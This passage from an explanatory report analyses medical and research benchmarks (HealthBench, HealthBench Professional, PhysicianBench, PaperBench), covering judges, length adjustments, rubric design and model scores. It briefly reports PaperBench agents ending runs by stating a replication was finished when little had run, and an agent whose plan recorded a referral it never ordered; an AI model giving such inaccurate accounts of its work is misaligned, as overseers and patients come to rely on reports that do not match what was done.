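| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full benchmark | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| o3, full benchmark | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Hard | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| o1, Hard | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Hard | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The weaker judge raised low scores and lowered high ones. On Consensus, where scores are normally high, the error rates of o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8–12% to around 20%. On Hard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose tenfold, which put it level with or slightly ahead of o1. A judge would produce this pattern if it missed some points that a reply earned and awarded some that it didn't. Such mistakes make good and bad models look more alike.

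Inspect Evals kept GPT-4o mini because it did about as well as two other small judges in the meta-evaluation. That is a reasonable way to choose among cheap judges, but it doesn't make their scores comparable with GPT-4.1's. Later papers also use different judges. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, for example, follows the same scoring procedure with GPT-4.

### Physicians' own answers

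OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies to the benchmark's conversations, some with no AI help and some with model replies that they could edit. Inspect Evals lists the results:

| Who wrote the reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 0.13 |
| Physicians with replies from September 2024 models (GPT-4o and o1-preview) | 0.31 |
| Physicians with replies from April 2025 models (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.48 |
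| April 2025 models alone | 0.49 |

The Decoder also reports that physicians could improve the September 2024 models' replies. By April 2025, the average difference their edits made was too small to matter (0.48 versus 0.49). So on the narrow task of writing replies that meet these criteria, the models had caught up with physicians working from the models' drafts.

The physicians' score of 0.13 is much harder to interpret as a measure of how good their advice is. OpenAI points out that physicians don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot. A busy physician may write three correct sentences and stop, while a model writes a page that covers the warning signs, the alternatives and when to seek help. Because 39% of the criteria measure completeness, the page will score higher even if both replies lead the patient to do the same thing. GPT-4.1 also graded replies that it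 had written itself, which could have helped the models a little.

ClinConsensus offers some independent support for this reading. Zheng and colleagues had physicians write answers to 285 of their cases, and a separate group of physicians graded them. The answers met only 34% of the criteria, or about ten out of 30. No AI judge was involved, so a biased machine can't explain the low figure. The physicians who wrote the criteria evidently listed far more than their colleagues would put in a normal answer. (Many in the pool who wrote and graded the answers were still in training, which may also have lowered the scores.)

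HealthBench also doesn't test most of what physicians do for patients, such as examining them physically and seeing them again when a treatment fails. A comparison of care would have to measure what happens to real patients, or at least how many errors clinicians make. Ravichandran and colleagues cite one such study by OpenAI and Penda Health, in which clinicians using an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Results like these are much more direct evidence of whether AI improves care than a HealthBench score of 0.49 against 0.13.

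### Scores in 2025

At the launch in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 led with 0.60. Grok 3 scored 0.54, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.52 and GPT-4o, from August 2024, 0.32. Three months later, GPT-5 with extended thinking scored 67.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, according to OpenAI's chart. It scored 46.2 on Hard, compared with 31.6 for o3. On Consensus, the score rose only from 92.8 to 95.7, because little room was left for improvement.

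OpenAI had not corrected any of these scores for length, which it began to do in later system cards.

### Length adjustment and the plateau of 2026

The correction for length is linear and leaves the score of a 2,000-character reply unchanged. On the full benchmark, each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100, and a shorter reply gains points at the same rate. The penalty per 500 characters is 3.92 points on Hard and 0.20 on Consensus. OpenAI doesn't tell the models about the penalty in their prompts.

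OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also applies this to the company's earlier models, so the models can be compared. The last row is from the card for GPT-6 Astra, whose health scores OpenAI revised on September 22, 2026 after finding a misconfigured test.

| Model | Average length in characters | Full benchmark, unadjusted | Full benchmark, adjusted | Hard, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 34.7 |
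| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 33.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 36.6 |

GPT-5.1 has the best unadjusted score in the table and the worst adjusted one, because its replies were more than twice as long as those of the newest models. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, a span of about a year, the unadjusted HealthBench scores of OpenAI's models fell, while their adjusted scores rose by only 0.6 points. The adjusted Consensus score also barely changed, going from 95.6 to 95.5.

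The length correction uses a fixed rate per character, so it treats a long reply that drafts a full clinical note the same as one that pads a simple answer. It also rewards brevity regardless of content, and an empty reply would get a bonus of almost 12 points on the full benchmark. The physicians' score of 0.13 predates the correction, which could have raised it to 0.25 at most.

OpenAI attributes the flat scores to HealthBench approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, above which differences mostly reflect noise in the test. A ceiling near 58 out of 100 is plausible because some criteria express what one physician would have wanted in a reply, and a model cannot guess all of them. OpenAI also reports that gains on HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark on which its models have improved a lot, predicted gains on its unpublished tests much better than gains on HealthBench did.

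The unadjusted scores complicate this explanation, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both scored above 63 with longer replies. The newer models are therefore missing points that earlier models could earn. Part of the plateau probably comes from OpenAI's decision to shorten replies, an effect that the adjustment only roughly cancels out.

GPT-5's score also fell, from 67.2 in August 2025 to 63.1 in the 2026 card, before any correction for length. On Hard, it fell from 46.2 to 41.6. OpenAI says it tests recent snapshots of older models and that results may differ slightly from earlier cards, but a four-point drop is larger than the gap between most neighbouring models in the table. The health section of the GPT-6 Astra card doesn't name the judge either, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI still uses GPT-4.1.

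Results from other developers are even harder to compare. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model with 31 billion parameters, applies the same length correction and reports a score of 41.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol on Hard, compared with OpenAI's 33.1. It tested the models with extended thinking turned off, which should normally lower a score. Replies averaged about 1,700 characters in both tests, so the correction can't explain the eight-point difference. In the same test, Claude Opus 5 scored 32.0 and KMed-31B 25.3. Those three scores can be compared with one another, but comparing KMed-31B's 25.3 with OpenAI's 33.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol would make the gap between the two models look half as large as it was under equal conditions.

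## Rubrics for clinicians' own work: HealthBench Professional and PhysicianBench

Two benchmarks from 2026 test AI on clinicians' work. HealthBench Professional, from OpenAI, grades a model's written replies to clinicians. PhysicianBench, from a team at Stanford University, grades agents that search a patient's records, place orders and write notes. Their scores are not comparable, because HealthBench Professional gives partial credit and PhysicianBench counts only cases that an agent completes in full.

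### How physicians wrote HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional has 525 cases. As in the original HealthBench, each case is a conversation and the tested model writes the next reply, but here the user is a clinician. The requests are of three kinds: consultation about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for medical staff.

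Three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated each rubric over three phases, settling disagreements about its criteria before grading began. A colleague can remove a criterion that reflects only its author's preference, or add a danger that the author forgot. This should raise the score that an excellent reply can reach. Adjudication can't remove disagreement about whether a reply meets a criterion, which was common in the original HealthBench's meta-evaluation.

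OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional over the original HealthBench for its best models, and independent tests support that advice. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of medical AI models, ran eight models on both benchmarks, ranging from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to much weaker ones. It kept HealthBench Professional and dropped the original because the original's scores separated the models poorly.

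OpenAI also asked physicians to answer cases in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians outscored these physicians. This is a stronger comparison than the one in the original HealthBench, because physicians with unlimited time have less reason to write a short reply. But they were still graded on how well their answers matched other physicians' lists of criteria. GPT-5.4 also scored higher inside ChatGPT for Clinicians than on its own, so its score there reflects the whole product, not only the model.

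### Cases chosen because OpenAI's models found them hard

OpenAI selected the cases partly because they were difficult for its own leading models at the time. This leaves room for scores to rise but makes models from different developers harder to compare.

Suppose two equally good models, A and B, are tested on the same 1,000 cases. Each handles 800 well and fails on 200, with 100 failures in common. On a benchmark made up only of the 200 cases that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. If half the benchmark comes from those cases and half from the whole pool, A scores 40% and B scores 65%. A new version of A that failed on different cases would also appear to have improved, even if it was no better overall.

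OpenAI's models of early 2026 were in A's position, so their scores probably understate how they compare with other developers' models. This effect could also explain part of the later rise in OpenAI's scores. But other features of the benchmark may favour OpenAI, because the conversations come from its own product and the judge is one of its models, GPT-5.4.

OpenAI's newer models still led in the *InclusionMed* tests, despite any handicap. Among the ten models with the best overall results, GPT-6 Astra scored highest on HealthBench Professional in all six named specialties. It beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.4 points in internal medicine (65.0 to 63.6) and by 7.0 points in obstetrics and gynaecology (74.0 to 67.0).

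All ten models scored higher on communication with patients (median 69.1) than on clinical decisions (55.5). The medians were lowest for medical calculation (47.0) and for safety and ethics (48.8). Safety and ethics scores ranged from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra, although the two models were only about four points apart on medical understanding.

### Raw and length-adjusted scores

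OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the length adjustment for HealthBench Professional as 1.47 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, for every 500 characters above 2,000:

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

A reply of 3,500 characters is 1,500 over the limit, so it loses 3 × 1.47, or about 4.4 points. A raw score of 60 would become 55.6. A reply of 1,000 characters gains 2.9 points. The rate is about half that of the original HealthBench, where the 3,500-character reply would lose 9 points.

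The adjustment is linear, so applying it to a model's average length should reproduce the published adjusted score. It does so for every model below, apart from rounding. The figures come from OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Average length in characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,616 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,863 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,400 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
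| GPT-5.4 | 3,308 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,228 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3,185 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

The adjustment lowers GPT-5.1's score by 8.4 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 3.5, but it doesn't change the order of the seven models. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the raw score rose by 17.2 points and the adjusted score by 18.5, so longer replies can't explain the progress. The adjusted score on the original HealthBench barely changed between the same two models.

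GPT-5.1 wrote long replies and had the best raw score on the original HealthBench, but it has the worst raw score on HealthBench Professional. Extra length seems to raise scores less on the professional cases, which fits the lower length penalty. GPT-6 Astra's replies were almost twice as long on HealthBench Professional as on the original, possibly because clinicians' requests need longer answers.

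### An agent in a copy of the record system

HealthBench Professional grades a model's reply to a conversation, while *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to find the facts and carry out the plan.

The 100 cases come from electronic consultations, in which a primary care physician sends a question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and answers in writing. Liu and colleagues started with 185 consultations and kept those that needed at least two steps of reasoning and several sources of data. The cases cover 21 specialties. The records come from real patients. To protect their privacy, the team shifted dates and laboratory values, removed some diagnoses and added irrelevant ones.

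An AI model helped draft the instructions and criteria. Eleven physicians reviewed the drafts, another AI system proposed edits in response, and the physicians approved or rejected each edit. Most of the reviewers specialised in internal medicine and none was a urologist, although three cases are in urology. This matters less than if they had written the answers themselves, because their job was to check each case against the original specialist's advice.

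The agent works in a separate copy of a record system that uses the same data standard as commercial hospital software. It has nine tools for searching the record, four for adding prescriptions, appointments, messages, and orders for tests or referrals, and one for saving written documents. A case takes an average of 27 tool calls.

### Program checks and rubric judgments in one case

PhysicianBench has 670 criteria, six to seven per case, which Liu and colleagues call checkpoints. They cover finding data, clinical reasoning, taking action and writing documents. The grading method depends on what a checkpoint tests.

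If the agent should have prescribed a statin, a program searches the record for a prescription with the right drug, dose range and frequency. It ignores entries from before the task began, so the agent gets no credit for a prescription that a doctor had already written. The agent's account of what it did does not affect the result of this check.

Other checkpoints have a definite answer that the agent may express in many ways. One example is a stroke-risk score for patients with an irregular heartbeat, which depends on age, sex and certain diagnoses. A program calculates the score from the record, an AI model finds the score in the agent's note, and the program compares the two. The AI model only has to read a number, which leaves much less room for error than judging quality.

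An AI judge grades the rest, such as whether a treatment plan gives patient-specific reasons and avoids unsafe advice. Its rubric lists the required elements and their correct values, and the judge returns pass, partial or fail.

Program checks can also grade work incorrectly. A program that looks for an expected prescription won't detect an additional, harmful one unless another checkpoint covers it. A risk score calculated from coded diagnoses could be wrong if a diagnosis appears only in a doctor's free-text notes, and the check would then fail an agent that used the notes to get the right score.

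A case counts as a success only if the agent passes every checkpoint, so a single wrong rejection by the judge fails the whole case. Suppose four checkpoints in a case depend on a judge that wrongly rejects 5% of good work, and its errors are independent. A flawless agent would pass all four only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Grading checkpoints with programs wherever possible reduces this problem. The physicians' review of the criteria doesn't address it, because the judge can still misapply a sound criterion.

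### Results by model

Liu and colleagues ran 12 models three times on each case, with the same simple scaffold and a limit of 100 turns.

| Model | Average tool calls | Full success rate | Cases solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.9 | 46.3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.2 | 31.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.2 | 29.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8 | 27.7% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 23.0% | 9% |
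| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 35.3 | 18.7% | 6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 42.4 | 17.0% | 5% |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 29.5 | 16.7% | 6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 28.0 | 13.7% | 2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 29.7 | 8.7% | 1% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 30.4 | 6.0% | 3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 16.7 | 5.3% | 1% |

GPT-5.5's lead is large, but the order of the next three models is uncertain. The paper gives a margin of error of 1.2 points for GPT-5.5's score, which matches the variation between its three runs. That margin doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 100 cases, which adds a standard error of about 5 points.

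Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 because it searched the record more thoroughly. In the cases where GPT-5.5 did better, it made many more tool calls and reported the recorded facts more accurately. Opus 4.6, for example, said one patient was not taking a type of stomach medicine that was in the record. But the number of searches can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi-K2.6 made slightly more calls than GPT-5.5 and completed only 17% of cases.

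The results in the table are from spring 2026, and all the leading models now have successors. In the later *InclusionMed* tests, the ten models with the best overall results failed 912 of the 6,700 PhysicianBench checkpoints they attempted (13.6%), or slightly less than one per case attempted. A model fails a case if it fails any checkpoint, so its full success rate can be much lower than its checkpoint pass rate.

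### Where the agents failed

Clinical reasoning accounted for about half of all failed checkpoints in both sets of tests, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it is the main bottleneck. But reasoning is also the most common type of checkpoint, so it would produce the most failures even if every type were equally hard. The failure rate within each type, which the *InclusionMed* results include, is a better measure of difficulty. Taking action had the highest median failure rate, at 17.4%, followed by documentation at 14.6%.

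Many of the reasoning failures were also less serious than they sound. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. More often, the agent had the right general idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. GPT-5.5's score of 46.3% therefore means that a physician would have had something to add or correct in more than half of the attempts, at least according to the rubric, not that those plans would have harmed patients.

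Documentation failures mostly followed from earlier mistakes, since a note based on a wrong diagnosis is wrong too. Failures to act most often happened because the agent described the correct action in its note but never entered it in the record.

Treatment appears to be harder than diagnosis for models on both benchmarks. All ten models in the *InclusionMed* analysis scored lower on planning and carrying out treatment than on assessment and diagnosis in HealthBench Professional, and eight did in PhysicianBench.

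### A referral that existed only in the plan

Liu and colleagues describe in detail one run by Claude Opus 4.6 that contains all four types of failure. The patient, a 69-year-old woman whose body produced too little of the stress hormone cortisol, had written to say that she felt worse despite treatment. The agent, acting as her hormone specialist, had to review her record and save a management plan.

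Her condition was secondary, which means the fault lay in the signals to her adrenal glands, not in the glands themselves. Long-term use of steroid eye drops and opioids had caused it. The agent retrieved a medication list that included steroid eye drops, but it concluded from a high laboratory value that the glands had failed. It then recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces a hormone her body was still making. The drug could have raised her blood pressure, lowered her potassium and overloaded her with fluid.

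A conversation test could detect that mistake, because the wrong diagnosis and the wrong drug both appear in the text. It would be less likely to detect a failure to find information, because the user usually supplies the relevant facts in the question. In PhysicianBench, the agent has to decide what to search for among dozens of diagnoses, test results and prescriptions.

In its plan, the agent also recommended an urgent referral to a cardiologist, but it never created the order. A judge that saw only the plan would mark "recommends an urgent cardiology referral" as met, while the program that checked the record found no referral. In a real hospital, no cardiologist would have received the request, and a colleague who read the plan might have assumed someone had already sent it.

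## Weighted trees of requirements: PaperBench

PaperBench gives credit for each part of the work, including code that never runs. PhysicianBench, by contrast, gives an agent no credit for a case if it fails any checkpoint. PaperBench does not use that rule because its tasks are much longer, and every agent in its first tests would have scored zero.

### What the agent hands in

The agent gets a machine-learning paper, an addendum of clarifications, and a computer with one graphics processor (GPU). It must write code from scratch to repeat the paper's experiments. Starace and colleagues chose the 20 papers from those that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had singled out as "oral" or "spotlight" papers.

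Agents may browse the web, but each paper comes with a list of forbidden sites, including the authors' code and any replications by others. Runs that broke this rule scored zero. Agents don't see the rubric, so they have to work out from the paper what needs replicating, though they know from the instructions that more important parts earn more credit and that experiments described only in an appendix don't count.

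The agent submits a folder of code with a script that runs everything. The evaluators copy the folder to a fresh machine and run the script there, so that the judge can distinguish results the code produces from numbers the agent typed into a file. The script may run for up to 12 hours, but in the first tests the agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes. A human expert needs at least several days to replicate one of these papers, so most of the scripts probably crashed early or covered only a small part of the experiments.

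### Which papers made it into the benchmark

GPT-4o first filtered out papers without substantial experiments and those that needed several machines, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. It also removed papers if at least three-quarters of the authors had affiliations that made cooperation unlikely, for example with certain commercial labs. The team picked papers at random from the rest, read each one to catch problems the filter had missed, and wrote to authors. Of the 42 they approached, 20 agreed to help.

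These filters keep the tasks feasible on one machine, but they exclude much of the research that AI companies do, such as training on large clusters or experimenting with their own unreleased models. A high score on PaperBench is therefore better evidence about university-scale research than about research at leading AI companies.

### Writing a rubric with the paper's author

Two research engineers drafted each rubric and colleagues reviewed it. One of the paper's authors then checked it, often over several rounds. The process took weeks per paper, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality. They also tried AI models such as o1, which were good at summarising a paper but could not reliably write a whole rubric.

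Research papers often leave out details, such as a setting the authors used. When the engineers found a gap, they asked the author and put the answer in the addendum. Without the addendum, an agent could fail a criterion merely because it guessed differently from the author. Some papers have a second addendum with reference information that only the judge sees.

Each rubric begins with a single requirement, that the paper has been reproduced. The engineers split this into the paper's main contributions, then kept splitting those into smaller requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. Some of these final requirements, called leaves, are tiny. One leaf in the rubric for a reinforcement-learning paper requires only that the program sort reward values into 32 bins in a particular way. The benchmark has 8,316 leaves, an average of 416 per paper.

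### Code, execution and results

The instructions for agents explain the three types of leaf with a toy paper whose only finding is that the word "strawberry" contains three r's. A code development leaf is met if the agent wrote a program that counts the letters. An execution leaf is met if the agent's script ran that program on the fresh machine, and a result match leaf is met if the output file contains the number 3.

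The judge sees different files for each type. The numbers in the last column are totals for all 20 rubrics.

| Type of leaf | Question for the judge | What the judge sees | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Does the code contain a correct implementation? | Documentation, source code, the agent's script | 3,674 (44%) |
| Execution | Did the fresh run carry out this step? | The same files and the log of the fresh run | 4,076 (49%) |
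| Result match | Do the results agree with the paper's? | Documentation, the script, the log and the files that the run produced, but no source code | 566 (7%) |

Real leaves are more technical. One of the 20 papers is about predicting which examples a language model will forget after someone corrects its mistakes. One code leaf for this paper is met if the agent wrote code to collect a certain model's predictions on a certain dataset. An execution leaf is met if the script tested one forecasting method on every combination of model and dataset and recorded the scores. A result leaf is met if those scores show that the method gets worse without one of its components. This last leaf requires the same trend as in the paper but not the same numbers, which is sensible because two honest runs of the same experiment rarely give identical figures.

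Result leaves alone would measure replication, since replicating a paper means matching its results. Starace and colleagues added the other two types so that agents would earn credit for partial progress. They considered using only code leaves, because correct code would produce the right results, but in practice nobody can be sure that code is correct without running it.

### From leaves to a replication score

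Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, as in the tree for the cat-sitting note. The weights reflect each part's importance to the paper, regardless of its difficulty.

Take an invented paper with one experiment and a rubric with three branches. Leaves in the same branch have equal weight.

| Branch | Weight | Leaves met | Branch score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
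| The method is implemented | 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| The experiment runs | 1 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The results match | 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole paper | 4 | | 2.00 ÷ 4 = 0.50 | 2.00 |

The submission scores 0.50 even though it reproduces none of the paper's results. PaperBench has no critical criteria, so a failed result does not reduce the credit for the code. PaperBenchX, a later benchmark, grades only what a fresh run reproduces. In the real PaperBench rubrics, the first split usually follows the paper's contributions, so one branch can contain all three types of leaf.

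A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, skips the fresh run and grades only the code leaves. It would give this same submission 0.75.

A leaf's influence on the score depends on its own weight and on the weights of all the branches above it. In the example, each code leaf determines 2/4 × 1/4, or one-eighth, of the score, while the single result leaf determines a quarter. If the rubric's author split the result leaf into ten equally weighted ones, each would determine a fortieth of the score, and together still a quarter. Adding detail to one part of a rubric therefore doesn't increase that part's share of the score.

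The rubrics vary widely in length. The shortest has 69 leaves. The longest, for a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations, has 1,963, of which 1,815 are execution leaves. That rubric contains almost a quarter of all the leaves in PaperBench, and the five longest together contain about two-thirds. But the benchmark score is a plain average over papers, so each paper counts equally regardless of the length of its rubric.

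Starace and colleagues concede that 20 papers is a small sample, but argue that the number can mislead because agents face thousands of separate requirements. This is only partly convincing, since leaves from the same paper often pass or fail together. If an agent's script crashes on its first line, all 1,815 of those execution leaves fail. For predicting how an agent would do on a new paper, the effective sample size is much closer to 20 than to 8,316.

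### How the judge grades one leaf

The judge (o3-mini in the main tests) handles each leaf separately:

1. Software picks out the relevant kinds of file. For code and execution leaves, these are source code, settings and documentation. For result leaves, they are documentation and text files with data that the fresh run created or changed.
2. If the files are too long for the model to read at once, the model ranks them by relevance to the leaf and receives up to ten of the highest-ranked ones.
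3. The model also receives the research paper, both addenda, the criterion, some of the criteria around it and the agent's script. For execution and result leaves, it gets the log of the fresh run as well.
4. The model describes what a correct submission would contain, compares this with the files, and gives a 1 or a 0 with its reasons.
5. Another model, GPT-4o, extracts the 1 or 0 from that answer.

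The ranking of files can cause mistakes because the model ranks them by name and location, without seeing their contents. When grading, the model is told that it has received every file in the submission and should treat anything missing as a failure, but it doesn't receive every file when the submission is large. Correct code in the file ranked eleventh could therefore fail its leaf, and an agent that gives its files clear names has an advantage unrelated to research. The software also keeps only text files for result leaves, so the judge wouldn't see a result that the agent saved only as an image of a graph.

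Grading each leaf separately is also expensive, because the model has to reread the paper each time. Grading one submission takes about 50 million input tokens and costs about $66. To reduce the cost, Starace and colleagues tried cutting off the lower levels of the tree and having the judge give each remaining branch a score between 0 and 1. For one submission, this cut the cost to a tenth and made the grading only slightly worse. They still call the method experimental, because it worked poorly in some other cases.

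### JudgeEval, the test of the judge

JudgeEval, PaperBench's meta-evaluation, compares the verdicts of several AI judges with those of human experts, who graded partial replications of five papers leaf by leaf. Four of the papers are from the benchmark and one is from a small development set. The PaperBench team wrote some of the replications from scratch and made others by modifying the original authors' code.

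| Judge | F1, all leaves | Code leaves | Execution leaves | Result leaves | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

The team chose o3-mini because it did almost as well as o1 at less than a tenth of the price. They estimate that a human expert would take 12 hours per submission, which would cost $1,200 at $100 an hour.

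All four AI judges were much better at grading result leaves than code leaves. This makes sense because grading a result leaf usually involves comparing numbers, while grading a code leaf means finding errors in a program by reading it. The weakness is serious for PaperBench because the agents in the first tests earned almost all their credit from code leaves, so their scores depend mostly on the verdicts that the judge gets wrong most often.

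The weakest agents' scores are some evidence that the judge doesn't pass code too easily. As an agent, o3-mini scored only 5% on code leaves in one setup, so the judge can't have wrongly passed much more than 5% of the code requirements in those submissions, by weight. But o3-mini often stopped early or struggled with its tools, so many of its submissions probably contained little code. Missing code is easier for a judge to reject than a long, plausible program with a subtle mistake.

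JudgeEval also treats the human grades as correct, so it can't show how often two experts would disagree about a leaf. Physicians often disagreed in HealthBench's meta-evaluation. Experts may disagree less here, because a leaf about the number of bins leaves little room for opinion, but that is a guess without a second set of human grades. Five papers is also a small sample, and newer tests of AI judges cover more kinds of work.

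### The first scores and the effect of the scaffold

Starace and colleagues ran six models in early 2025, three times on each paper, for up to 12 hours per run. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much a score can depend on the scaffold.

The main scaffold, BasicAgent, gives a model a command line, a tool for running Python code, a web browser and a file reader, and lets it work until it ends the run or time runs out. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, some because they reported the replication finished and others because they reported a problem they couldn't solve. The team therefore built a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which doesn't let the model stop early and prompts it at every turn to take only the next step.

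All the figures in the table are percentages.

| Model and scaffold | Replication score | Code leaves | Execution leaves | Result leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini, BasicAgent | 2.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
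| o3-mini, IterativeAgent | 8.5 | 16.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, BasicAgent | 6.0 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, BasicAgent | 4.1 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, BasicAgent | 3.2 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Claude led o1 by almost 8 points with BasicAgent and trailed it by more than 8 with IterativeAgent. Starace and colleagues think the new prompts happened to suit OpenAI's reasoning models. They suspect Claude could have stayed ahead if they had kept BasicAgent and only removed the option of stopping early, but they didn't test this. The results show which model did better with each scaffold, but not which was better at replicating papers.

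o1's improvement also came entirely from code leaves. Its score on those more than doubled, while its score on execution leaves fell slightly and it still matched no results. Forcing o1 to keep working made it write much more code, but no more of that code did what it was supposed to do on the fresh machine.

The weight of the code leaves can also be estimated roughly from these scores. With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 24.4% overall, with 43.3% on code leaves and very little on the rest. Code leaves must therefore carry roughly half the weight, so an agent could score about 50% by writing perfect code, even if the code was never run.

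Scores varied widely between papers and between runs. Claude's average with BasicAgent was 5% on one paper and 41% on another. With IterativeAgent, o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts at the same paper. The published margin of error for Claude's 21.0% is 0.8 points, but it reflects only the variation between runs. If the 20 papers are treated as a sample from a larger set, the differences between them imply a standard error of about 2 points, which is still small enough to distinguish Claude's score from o1's in the main test.

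Starace and colleagues recommend several runs per paper for this reason, but few research groups could easily afford them. A 12-hour attempt by o1 cost about $400, so one attempt at every paper cost about $8,000, not counting grading.

### PhD researchers against o1

For a human baseline, the team recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one. Between them, they made three separate attempts at each of four papers, and the team matched people with the papers they felt most confident about. Participants had the same type of instructions as the agents and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. They worked part-time for up to four weeks, but after the first week only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued.

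On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. (The attempt at the fourth paper ended after 24 hours.) o1 was ahead at first because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, while the humans were probably still reading. It hardly improved after that, and the humans overtook it after about 24 hours. On all 20 papers, tripling o1's time from 12 to 36 hours raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

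The comparison favours the humans in some ways. It uses the best of three human attempts, but o1's result appears to be an average over three runs. The humans also worked on papers that suited them and could ask an AI model for help. The 41.4% therefore better reflects what a well-matched expert with AI tools can do in 48 hours than what a typical researcher could do alone. The finding that the humans kept improving while o1 stalled is more convincing than the exact size of the gap, because it concerns how each score changed over time.

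The humans didn't come close to replicating the papers either. Their best attempts scored 72.4% on code leaves, 20.4% on execution leaves and 8.9% on result leaves. They would presumably have scored higher with more time, but perhaps almost no one could reach 100%. Starace and colleagues don't expect even the original authors' code to do so, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs.

### What the code-only version measures

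PaperBench Code-Dev needs no GPU, and grading costs about $10 per submission instead of $66. Starace and colleagues expect that agents would need only half the time, since they don't have to run experiments. This would lower the cost of attempting every paper once to about $4,000.

o1 scored 43.4% on this version with IterativeAgent, almost exactly its 43.3% on the code leaves of the full test. The code-only version therefore seems to be a fair measure of how well an agent writes code for a paper, at least on average and for this one model. It is a much poorer measure of replication. o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, which means that differences in one explain less than a quarter of the differences in the other. Some of that weakness may come from chance, given how much the scores vary between runs. But code that looks right and code that produces the right results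 are also different achievements, and the code-only version can't tell them apart.

The team suggests using Code-Dev only as a rough preliminary test. The same model with the same scaffold scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark, so readers need to know which version a PaperBench score comes from.

### Later scores in OpenAI's system cards

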